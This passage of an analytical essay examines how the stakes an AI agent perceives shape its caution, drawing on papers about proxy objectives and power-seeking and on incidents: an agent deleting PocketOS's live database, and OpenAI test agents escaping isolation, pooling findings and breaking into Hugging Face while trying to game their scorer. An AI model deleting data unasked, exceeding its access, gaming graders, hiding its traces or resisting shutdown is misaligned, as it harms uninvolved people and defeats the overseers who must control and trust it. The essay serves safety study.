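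In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give as a reason that the things people value compete for the same resources. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value. A constraint rules out some combinations, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. The designers give the agent a proxy objective that rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one of the L. The agent then gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

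Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention has fallen to its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. That would improve the agent's score, so the process could not have finished.

This theorem alone doesn't guarantee harm, because the process may never settle, or may settle on a state that isn't bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem adds conditions that guarantee it. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall far enough. Optimising the proxy will then eventually bring human welfare down to any given level, however low.

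They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and welfare is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Because well-being and diversity are hard to measure, the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, welfare rises, then levels off and falls. The numbers below satisfy the same constraint, with no attribute allowed below zero, but they are not from their paper.

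| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

An agent that runs out of effort at a score of 10 leaves people better off than one that continues to the maximum. The last 1% of the score, from 14 to 14.14, lowers people's welfare by 1.86, more than a tenth of what they had left. The bounded-search objection is right about this kind of harm, because the harm comes from continuing to optimise. Both theorems describe an agent that never stops optimising, but an agent with little at stake stops early.

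Russell's remark has also met objections that apply to agents with modest aims. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that the remark is less obviously true when the variables in the objective only need to reach ordinary values, though the post's title warns that keeping a variable steady can be dangerous too. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. Uncertainty gives an agent some reason to leave unfamiliar things alone, since disturbing them might hurt its score. But this protects only things the agent suspects might affect its score, which do not include the land records.

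### When limited capability is enough

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a general case for limited agents in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that designers could not write a safe objective that rewards outcomes in advance of deploying the agent. Describing a single outcome of a complex task might take terabytes, and because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, designers would have to describe perhaps millions or billions of them. This estimate is loose, and the main theorem behind it assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. They extend the theorem to agents that generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and expect that designers would still have to describe a very large amount.

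They compare a highly capable agent that has such an objective with an "uninformed" policy, such as an untrained neural network, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. Under their conditions, an uninformed policy is useless but harmless, and only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent could loosen the thresholds to reduce outages, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that made random changes would struggle to write code that the utility would accept.

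They then keep the agent close to the harmless policies and vary how hard it optimises. Their result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that some proxy and some level of optimisation will do better than the harmless baseline, however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about what people want. The theorem requires only that some harmless policies are actually better than others. It shows that a suitable level exists but does not give a way to find it.

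The claim that simple behaviour is safe depends on clumsy actions failing. On the grid, somebody reviews the code and may catch a clumsy action. But an agent with permission to delete a folder can destroy its contents without any skill. Marklund and colleagues allow for "small hiccups" from random behaviour, but whether these stay small depends on what the agent can affect with a single command.

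### Objectives that count the harm a little

Language models probably seldom give no weight at all to something people care about. Developers train them on human writing and human ratings, so it is reasonable to infer that their choices give some weight to other people's files, although Marklund and colleagues point out that a model whose training has ended is not explicitly optimising anything. A more realistic worry is that a model gives some weight to everything people care about, but in the wrong proportions.

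Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a proxy with no missing attributes can still lead to disaster if it weights them wrongly. They were responding to Neth's (2026) criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only proxies with missing attributes. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. Every efficient compromise between meals and satisfaction is the best one for some objective that rises with both. This includes the extreme where the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible.

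Cross and colleagues stress that they prove such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Their result also depends on which combinations are possible. Like Marklund and colleagues, they favour limiting how hard an agent optimises, for instance with quantilizers.

Giving harm to people a low weight is much better than giving it none, because an agent that gives it any weight will check when the possible harm is large enough, which is roughly what people would want. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a folder holds records whose loss would do people 1,000 units of harm, and the agent gives that harm a fraction w of the weight that people give it. If the agent can prevent the loss by looking, the expected benefit of looking, as the agent values it, is 0.05 × 1,000 × w = 50w. If the effort of looking counts as 1 unit, the agent looks whenever w is above 0.02. For a loss of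 1,000,000 units, it looks whenever w is above 0.00002.

This reassurance depends on the agent scoring a loss a thousand times larger as a thousand times worse. Many objectives don't work that way.

### Losses with a floor

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when they run out of a resource. Each agent has a budget, b, which rises and falls with its rewards. Once the budget reaches zero, the agent can neither earn nor lose any more. An agent with a budget of 10 therefore loses only 10 from an outcome worth −100. In general, an agent's effective reward is max(−b, R), where R is the original reward. A financial agent is in this position if its rewards stop when the company goes bankrupt, while the owner remains liable for the debts.

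In the main example, an AI assistant answers a user's questions, and its budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left.

| Option | Possible results | True expected reward | Expected reward for the agent |
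|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for people, with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But the agent can lose at most 10, so it calculates 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 for the moderate answer and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 for the very detailed one. It therefore chooses the very detailed answer, which carries a 5% chance of a loss of 100 for people. It makes the same choice at any budget below 50.

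The floor also reduces the agent's reason to think. Suppose the assistant could find out in advance whether the very detailed answer would go badly, and give the moderate one if so. This would raise the agent's expected reward from 9 to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9, a gain of 0.9. It would raise people's expected reward from 4.5 to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7 = 9.85, a gain of 5.35. If finding out lowers the reward by 2, people would want the agent to do it, but the agent would have no reason to.

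Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome has no effect, because at a budget of 10 the agent loses 10 whether the penalty is a hundred or a million. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that designers have to reward safer outcomes instead. Here, raising the reward for a neutral user from 1 to something above 9 would make the agent ask for more detail.

Any score with a lowest value has a similar effect. If a coding agent gets 1 when its program passes a test and 0 when it fails, a failure that destroys the customer's database gets the same score as one that leaves it intact. An agent that expects to fail anyway therefore can't lower its score by trying something reckless.

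The theory of Jarne Ornia and colleagues assumes a perfectly rational agent, a single resource and known probabilities. The calculation about finding out in advance extends their example. Still, the floor does not depend on any weakness in the agent's reasoning, so better reasoning would not remove it.

### Harm after the agent has finished

An agent's horizon is how far into the future its objective or its planning reaches. Suppose an agent must cut a firm's storage bill, and deleting the old backups would save 600 a year. Each year there is a 2% chance that the firm will need the backups, and being without them would cost 100,000. Deleting them would therefore cost the firm an average of 2,000 a year to save 600. But suppose the agent's score is final on the day it finishes, and includes the full year's saving but only that day's share of the risk, about 5.50. Deleting the backups then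 raises the score by almost 600, so the agent deletes them.

A gradual horizon can have much the same effect. Many learning systems discount later rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a loss of 10,000 that arrives after 1,000 steps counts as about 0.43, so the agent would not give up 1 unit of reward now for a check that would prevent the loss.

In the model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an agent with a small budget takes risks when only a few rounds remain and becomes cautious when many remain. The assistant can expect to earn about 7 in each later round, so a 5% chance of ending the conversation lowers its expected earnings by roughly 0.35 for every round still to come. The total loss is 3.5 with ten rounds left and 70 with two hundred. In one of their comparisons, the agent took the risky action with a horizon of 100 rounds but not with 200.

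This caution protects the user only because, in the example, harming the user also ends the conversation, and with it the agent's later rewards. If the detailed answer harmed the user a month after the last round, a longer conversation would not make the agent more careful.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also note that limited computing power may force an agent to use a shorter horizon than people would choose, since planning further ahead takes more computation. This counts against the bounded-search objection, because an agent with too little computing power to find ingenious plans can also miss the later consequences of ordinary ones.

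### Which outcomes an agent considers

Even an agent that looks ahead cannot consider everything that might happen. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, ask which outcomes a person with little time should imagine. Their answer is that people should give extra attention to the most important outcomes, even when others are more probable. In their model, which they call utility-weighted sampling, the decision-maker estimates the value of an action by simulating a few of its outcomes. The chance of simulating outcome o is proportional to

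p(o) × |u(o) − ū|,

where p(o) is its probability, u(o) is its value to the decision-maker and ū is the average value of all the outcomes. The decision-maker then gives the over-sampled outcomes less weight, to correct for having imagined them too often. Lieder and colleagues use the model to explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen.

The extra attention goes to outcomes that are extreme for the decision-maker. Suppose an agent plans a route for a chemical tanker. There is a 90% chance that the load arrives on time, which is worth 10 to the agent, a 9% chance that it arrives late, which is worth 0, and a 1% chance that the tanker spills part of it into a river. How often the agent imagines the spill depends on how its objective scores a spill.

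| How the agent's objective treats a spill | Value of a spill | Share of simulations showing a spill |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it, because the tanker still arrives on time | 10 | about 0.5% |
| Scores it as a failed delivery, the lowest score | 0 | 5% |
| Counts the damage to the river | −10,000 | 50% |

In the first row, for example, the average value is 9.1. The three outcomes get weights of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, 0.09 × 9.1 = 0.819 and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the spill, the last of the three, gets about 0.5% of the total weight. An agent that simulates 20 outcomes would then have about a one in ten chance of simulating the spill. In the last row, it would almost certainly simulate it, even though the probability of a spill and the damage to the river are the same in every row.

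The omission is worse when the agent chooses between two routes. In Lieder (2016), a set of slides on the same model, the chance of imagining an event is proportional to its probability times the difference in value between the two options if it happens. If a flood would cause a spill on one route but not the other, and the agent gives both outcomes the same value, that difference is zero and the agent would never imagine the flood.

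An agent can also value an outcome correctly and still give it too little attention. In an experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned about gambles from experience chose as though rare events happened less often than they did. The effect was weaker when the rare event was also extreme, but it persisted. One likely reason is that people rely on small samples, which may not include the rare event. An agent that simulated 20 outcomes, without sampling extreme ones more often than they occur, would miss a 1% event 82% of the time.

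Lieder and colleagues built their model for people, so it doesn't establish whether language models divide their attention in this way. Another difficulty is that a decision-maker needs some idea of how bad an outcome would be before deciding whether to imagine it, and an agent that has never connected a folder name with land records has no such idea.

### What a short search prevents

In all these cases the agent has little reason to search for long, which does lower the chance of harm that takes a long search to plan. Suppose the agent could permanently free disk space by shutting down the town's record-keeping system. It would have to think of the plan, find out whether it had permission and work out the steps. An agent that stops at the first adequate plan is unlikely to get that far.

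The agent may still delete the land records. This is careless harm, which comes from a plan that the agent adopted without checking its side effects. Its probability is the share of harmful plans among those the agent would accept, which can be much higher than the share among all plans. Suppose that 2 of the disk's 40 folders (5%) hold something irreplaceable. Only 4 folders are big enough to free the space in one step, and because archives tend to be large, one of them holds the land records. An agent that deletes the first big enough folder it finds has a 25% chance of destroying the records.

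Comparing all four folders and choosing the best-scoring one would leave the chance at 25%, unless the contents are related to the score. Looking inside would help, but that is a different use of effort from comparing more plans. An agent with spare computing power will use it on whatever improves its score, but looking inside still has a value of −0.01.

When little is at stake for the agent in a situation, it may also face that situation often. If one small errand in 10,000 destroys something irreplaceable, a million errands destroy a hundred such things, though none of the errands seemed important to the agent.

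### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Most of the public details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database and the backups stored with it in a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

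The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion wiped out months of data. A later press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the story had a "happy ending" thanks to Railway's help, so the loss may not have been permanent.

This appears to be careless harm, not the result of an ingenious plan found through a long search. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the error should have stayed within staging, the separate environment where developers test. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive command nobody requested, and had not understood how Railway's storage volumes behave across environments.

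The stakes may have been low for the agent. If the model's goals, whatever they are, gave little weight to the customers' data, checking would have been worth almost nothing to it. But incompetence explains the events just as well. The agent might have cared a great deal about the data and still been wrongly sure that the volume belonged to the test system. The driver on the cliff road was also sure, but she was right about the road. Or the agent might have been unsure and failed to recognise that a check was worth the trouble.

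The agent's own explanation is weak evidence for deciding between these. It admitted that it guessed, which suggests that it was unsure, and that it did not understand the volumes, which suggests a simple mistake. But a language model that is asked why it did something produces its explanation afterward, and that explanation may not describe what led to the command. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, but an AI system wrote that summary. Incompetence is the simpler explanation because it needs no assumption about the model's objective. A better test would keep the command the same and vary only what the model believes it will destroy.

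Crane put more weight on the systems around the agent than on its decision. Railway's interface let one request erase a volume without asking for confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens had broad permissions. Changing these arrangements would reduce the harm a single command could do, whether the agent was indifferent or confused. For example, a token that works only in the test system would protect the live data in either case.

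Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies in their model. The first is for the agent to leave every attribute that the proxy does not mention as it is, so that any improvement in the proxy is also an improvement for people. They admit that this is hard when the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. An agent that does not know which environment a volume belongs to, for example, cannot reliably leave the live data alone. The second is for people to update the objective as the agent works. This succeeds only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and at PocketOS they would have had nine seconds.

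## Much at stake for the agent, little for people

The agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds, but an agent can also do damage after days of work on a task that hardly matters to anyone. The agent's objective may give the task far more weight than people do, while whoever assigned the task may expect the agent to put in little effort, as a person would.

### Equal rewards for unequal tasks

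Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the agent's behaviour more likely if the score was good. The simplest score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose a developer scores two tasks this way. In one, the agent writes code that calculates doses for a hospital's drug pumps. In the other, it changes the time shown on a post on a practice social media site. A mistake in the pump code could kill people, but a pass scores 1 in both tasks.

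The agent's chance of passing differs between the two tasks. Suppose its first draft of the pump code passes 99.9% of the time. Further thought can add at most 0.001 to its expected score. Suppose also that the site has no button for changing the time of the post, and the obvious workarounds succeed only 5% of the time. Further thought about the post can add up to 0.95. If each step of thinking lowers the score by 0.0001, the agent has reason to take at most 10 more steps on the pumps and up to 9,500 on the post. It works longest on tasks where it is unsure of passing and more thought might help, regardless of how much people have to lose.

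The post is a real example from an OpenAI technical report of August 2026. The instructions required the post's time to read noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, took full control of the machine it was running on, and changed the time. In May 2026, another agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent reasoned for a long time, then tried and failed to break through to the internet.

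These cases don't show that OpenAI rewarded every task equally, and a developer can give some tasks more weight. But OpenAI reports that the model received a positive reward in cases like the post, which can reinforce that behavior. In one of the training runs behind the model that later drove the break-in at Hugging Face, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

An agent may also lose almost nothing by thinking longer. Developers often give an agent a fixed allowance of computing and don't penalize the agent for using all of it. In Kinniment's ticket game, a player with 10,000 free tickets should open every one, however small the prize, because another ticket can't leave her worse off. Likewise, if thinking longer carries no penalty, even a tiny stake justifies searching until the allowance runs out.

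A trained agent does not necessarily pursue the reward used in training. Training might produce an agent that chooses whatever it expects to pass, or one that has a habit of not giving up. Either agent would work on the post for a long time.

### Targets that an agent can meet in full

An agent with a pass-or-fail score might not stop once it has a plan that will probably pass. In an example from *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016), designers tell an agent to fill a cauldron and score the result 1 if it holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent can't be certain that the cauldron will stay full, since something might break or somebody might remove the water. It could raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. That plan therefore has a higher expected score than carrying four buckets and shutting down.

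An agent with a 99% chance of earning a reward of 1 can still gain up to 0.01 by thinking further. If each step of thinking reduces the reward by a millionth, the agent could take up to 10,000 steps before the total reduction exceeded the largest possible gain.

How many steps the agent takes depends on how much they help. Suppose each round of checking takes 100 steps, carries a penalty of 0.0001, and removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure. The first round gains 0.001, the second 0.0009, and so on. The 22nd round gains about 0.00011, which is still more than the penalty, but the 23rd gains less. The agent therefore thinks for another 2,200 steps about a task it was already 99% sure to complete, and its chance of failure falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If each round removed half the remaining chance of failure, the agent would stop after six rounds.

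Designers could instead build an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, and so has no reason to search for a slightly higher score. Yudkowsky objects that flooding the room also meets this threshold. If some part of the agent ranks plans by another measure, such as how little disk space they need, the agent could still choose the flood over the four buckets. A fixed threshold therefore removes the reason for a long search but does not guarantee that the agent will choose an ordinary plan.

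### Limited and unlimited goals

One objection is that an agent with a limited target is still less dangerous than one with an unlimited goal. Suppose a drastic plan has a 1% chance of giving the agent control of vast resources, and otherwise fails completely. An agent that values every additional paperclip might value success a billion times as much as its ordinary plan. The gamble is then worth ten million times as much as the ordinary plan, so the agent takes it. The agent with the cauldron would average 0.01 with the drastic plan and 0.99 with the buckets, so it carries the buckets.

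The objection is right about gambles like this. An agent with a limited target rejects a drastic plan that works 98% of the time if an ordinary one works 99% of the time. Greater ability might make such an agent even safer, because it would be better at judging whether it has succeeded and so have less doubt to remove.

But this protection depends on the ordinary plan being good. If ordinary methods work one time in a thousand, a drastic plan that works one time in a hundred is ten times better, even though the reward can never exceed 1. An impossible task can therefore push an agent with a limited target towards the same gamble that an agent with an unlimited target would take.

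The protection also works only if the drastic plan puts the ordinary success at risk. An agent can fill the cauldron first and then guard it against anyone who might empty it. If guarding fails, the agent is no worse off than if it had not tried. It can gain at most 0.01 by guarding, but that is reason enough if it gives up less than it gains.

### Which plans count

The range of outcomes for people depends on which of the agent's options one counts. For the post, a person might edit the time, ask an administrator or give up, and the difference between these is trivial. An agent that searches for thousands of steps may also find a way to take control of the machine, which could hold other people's data, and this option widens the range for people even though the task is the same.

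Examining more plans can't make this range smaller, because the best and worst plans found so far are still among the options. To see how quickly it can grow, suppose that ordinary plans differ by at most 1 in their value to people, that one plan in 100,000 causes a loss of 10,000, and that the agent finds plans at random.

| Plans the agent examines | Chance that a ruinous plan is among them | Average ruinous loss within the agent's reach |
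|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 6,300 |

The same instructions set a low-stakes task for an agent that examines ten plans and a high-stakes task for one that examines 100,000. The second agent won't necessarily choose the ruinous plan, but on a pass-or-fail task it will if that plan gives the best chance of passing, which is most likely when the ordinary plans fail.

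Yudkowsky warned of this change. Because of it, testing an agent with a small computing allowance may be a poor guide to how it will behave on the same task with a large one.

Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting avoids the problem by counting every output a system could produce. By that standard, an agent that can run commands on a networked computer is almost never in a low-stakes setting, even when it is changing the time on a post. This is the safer way to classify tasks, but it puts most errands in the same class as running a power grid. Counting only the plans an agent is likely to reach distinguishes tasks better, but the stakes for people then depend on the agent's skill, its access to other systems and how much computing it can use, as well as on the task.

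A chess program that can only make legal moves endangers no one, however long it searches, because every plan it can find consists of chess moves. An agent that plays chess by running commands on a computer may have the same objective, but its search could reach plans that have nothing to do with chess.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published its technical report on the incident, and three outside researchers published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

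The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", to prove it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days. It had turned off some of its products' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

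Very little depended on any single task, because the test has 898 of them and one pass moves the overall score by about a tenth of a percentage point. A pass earned by cheating would be worse than useless to OpenAI, because it would overstate the model's ability. When an agent could not solve a task, an honest failure was the most useful result for people.

Many agents could not solve their tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate with one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release,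 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account and a computing environment belonging to customers of two other companies. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's research systems until 19 July.

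The damage could have been greater. Hugging Face found no unauthorised release and no effect on the material it publishes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that realised it could delete machines Hugging Face was running, but held back because of the "huge ethical risks". By then, the agents could have disrupted a company that had nothing to do with the test.

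### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to make a forbidden answer look legitimate. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and any of them could have passed by submitting the flag.

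Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. They had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each agent.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared systems or credentials | 66 |
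| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The same system judged that about 60 agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI emphasizes the solutions more, and says that the agents tried to cheat by finding answers online. Either way, the agents were looking for something that would help them pass, and Hugging Face seemed to be a place where they might find it. In Infosecurity Magazine's account, the company was a shortcut rather than a target, and the test did not measure harm to others.

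This resembles Yudkowsky's cauldron. The agents had an answer but doubted that it would be accepted, and reducing that doubt was worth a great deal of effort to them. Suppose an agent gave its flag a 30% chance of being accepted. With the earlier penalty of one millionth per step, raising that chance to 100% would be worth up to 700,000 more steps.

Some agents reasoned in almost these terms. One dropped an experiment it had prepared on the scorer because it estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk of spoiling its own result might be above 20%. Others believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag improperly, and agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The limited target restrained the agent that expected to pass, but not those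 that expected to fail.

The effort seems to have gained them nothing, since OpenAI says the evaluation scores did not improve, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*. But a search can be rational given the agent's objective and still fail because the agent is wrong about what it needs to find.

### Persistence, permission and numbers

The agents may have kept going because of how OpenAI trained them, without weighing what a pass was worth. OpenAI trained the research model to be highly persistent and reports that its models rarely gave up on any of the tasks. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to join the message board. Of the tasks the agents discussed there, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved, which make up only 22% of the test. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This pattern fits agents that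 work until they have the best chance of a pass, but it also fits agents with a habit of not stopping, since only the unsolved tasks would keep them working.

A reader of Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post about the incident suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete the task. That fits either explanation, because the dispute is over why it tried so hard.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation contradicts the first claim. The instructions limited agents to the specified weakness, and Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their actions were not allowed. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent refused to take part because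 the activity was malicious. Among roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered reporting the behaviour to humans, but none did.

Permission may still have made a difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises outside systems during the same test. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. An agent that cared only about passing would have as much reason to break out under either set of instructions, unless the instructions changed its view of what the scorer would accept. The agents' choices therefore probably also reflected some sense of which rules applied to them. They seem to have known the rules in July and given them little weight. Some of them also treated the other agents as an authority that could approve or forbid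 an action.

The number of agents also mattered. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have achieved some of the group's results alone. Sharing discoveries multiplies search width. In the example where one plan in 100,000 is ruinous, an agent that examines 100 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. If 700 agents each examine 100 different plans and share what they find, there is about a 50% chance that they all learn of one. Limiting each agent's search therefore does little if the agents can pool their results.

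Cooperation also complicates the idea that each agent was working only to pass its own task. Most agents shared what they found with no clear benefit to their own task, and some described their help as altruistic. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, which could have made cooperation a habit. Or the agents may have wanted the whole group to pass. If so, they had much more at stake than one task, and an agent with no hope of passing still had a reason to continue.

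### What the records reveal about the objective

Investigators can read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave afterwards. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that most of these agents acted to pass the test and did not weigh harm to Hugging Face heavily enough to stop. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This phrase describes the gap between what the company wanted and what the agents did, but it doesn't identify the agents' objective.

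The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the research model themselves. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

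An experiment could separate the explanations better than the records can. Researchers could give agents the same impossible tasks and the correct flags, and truthfully tell half of them that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that aim to pass should submit the flag and stop. Agents with a habit of persistence might keep exploring, and agents that aim to help the group might stay to help others whose answers are still in doubt. Researchers could then vary the reward for passing the same tasks to test whether the agents' effort depends on the size of the stakes.

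Later reports raise the same question about more ordinary work. In October 2026, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security said OpenAI agents had collected data from 55 websites, including those of American government agencies, and had deleted records of their activity or made them inaccessible. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, OpenAI said most of the activity involved "routine research tasks". If so, the agents went to unusual lengths over work that mattered little to anyone. But the firm could not tell whether the agents had meant to hide their activity or were working around restrictions in a test.

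## Much at stake for both

The agents that broke into Hugging Face sought credentials and access to other machines because these might help them pass a test. The same things would have helped with almost any other task. This is the best reason to expect that what matters greatly to an agent will also matter greatly to people. An agent with a long-range objective usually does better if it keeps running and controls more resources, and if nobody makes large changes it can't reverse. People also need those resources, want to be able to switch the agent off, and have to live with any permanent change.

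### Why power is useful for so many goals

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. His standard example is a chess robot whose objective rewards only winning games against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains that the robot has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. If it believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, since nothing in its objective counts against murder. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy it chess tutors and more computing.

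Self-Aware Systems' *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016) states each of these tendencies as a conditional. If the goal is good chess, and more resources lead to better chess, then the system should try to get more resources. The condition about resources matters because a robot that already plays as well as its objective can measure gains nothing from another computer.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom lists five that many agents would share: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. The argument is as follows, with a last step added to include people.

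1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals and situations, an agent is more likely to succeed if it still exists, still has the goal and controls more resources.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise this.
4. The gain is worth what it costs the agent, and nothing else the agent values outweighs it.
5. Therefore the agent is likely to pursue these things.
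6. People depend on the same resources and on being able to stop the agent, so they have a great deal at stake too.

Bostrom mostly discusses an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's, for which steps 3 and 4 are easiest to accept. He admits that step 4 can fail, because an agent without efficient technology may not gain enough from more resources to justify acquiring them, and rivals may already have taken what is available. Intelligence can also use more resources than it is worth. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

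When expansion takes little effort, modest goals don't make an agent safe. Bostrom's example is an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have a reason to collect resources from distant space, because it could use them to compute better plans for the planet and build stronger defences around it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically. It defines the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals, and proves that under certain conditions most goals favour keeping options open.

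Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off permanently or enter a corridor with three rooms, choose one and stay there forever. Its objective gives these four final states the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent cares only about the long run. Being off has the top score in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. With 99 rooms, being off would be best in only one in a hundred of the possible orders.

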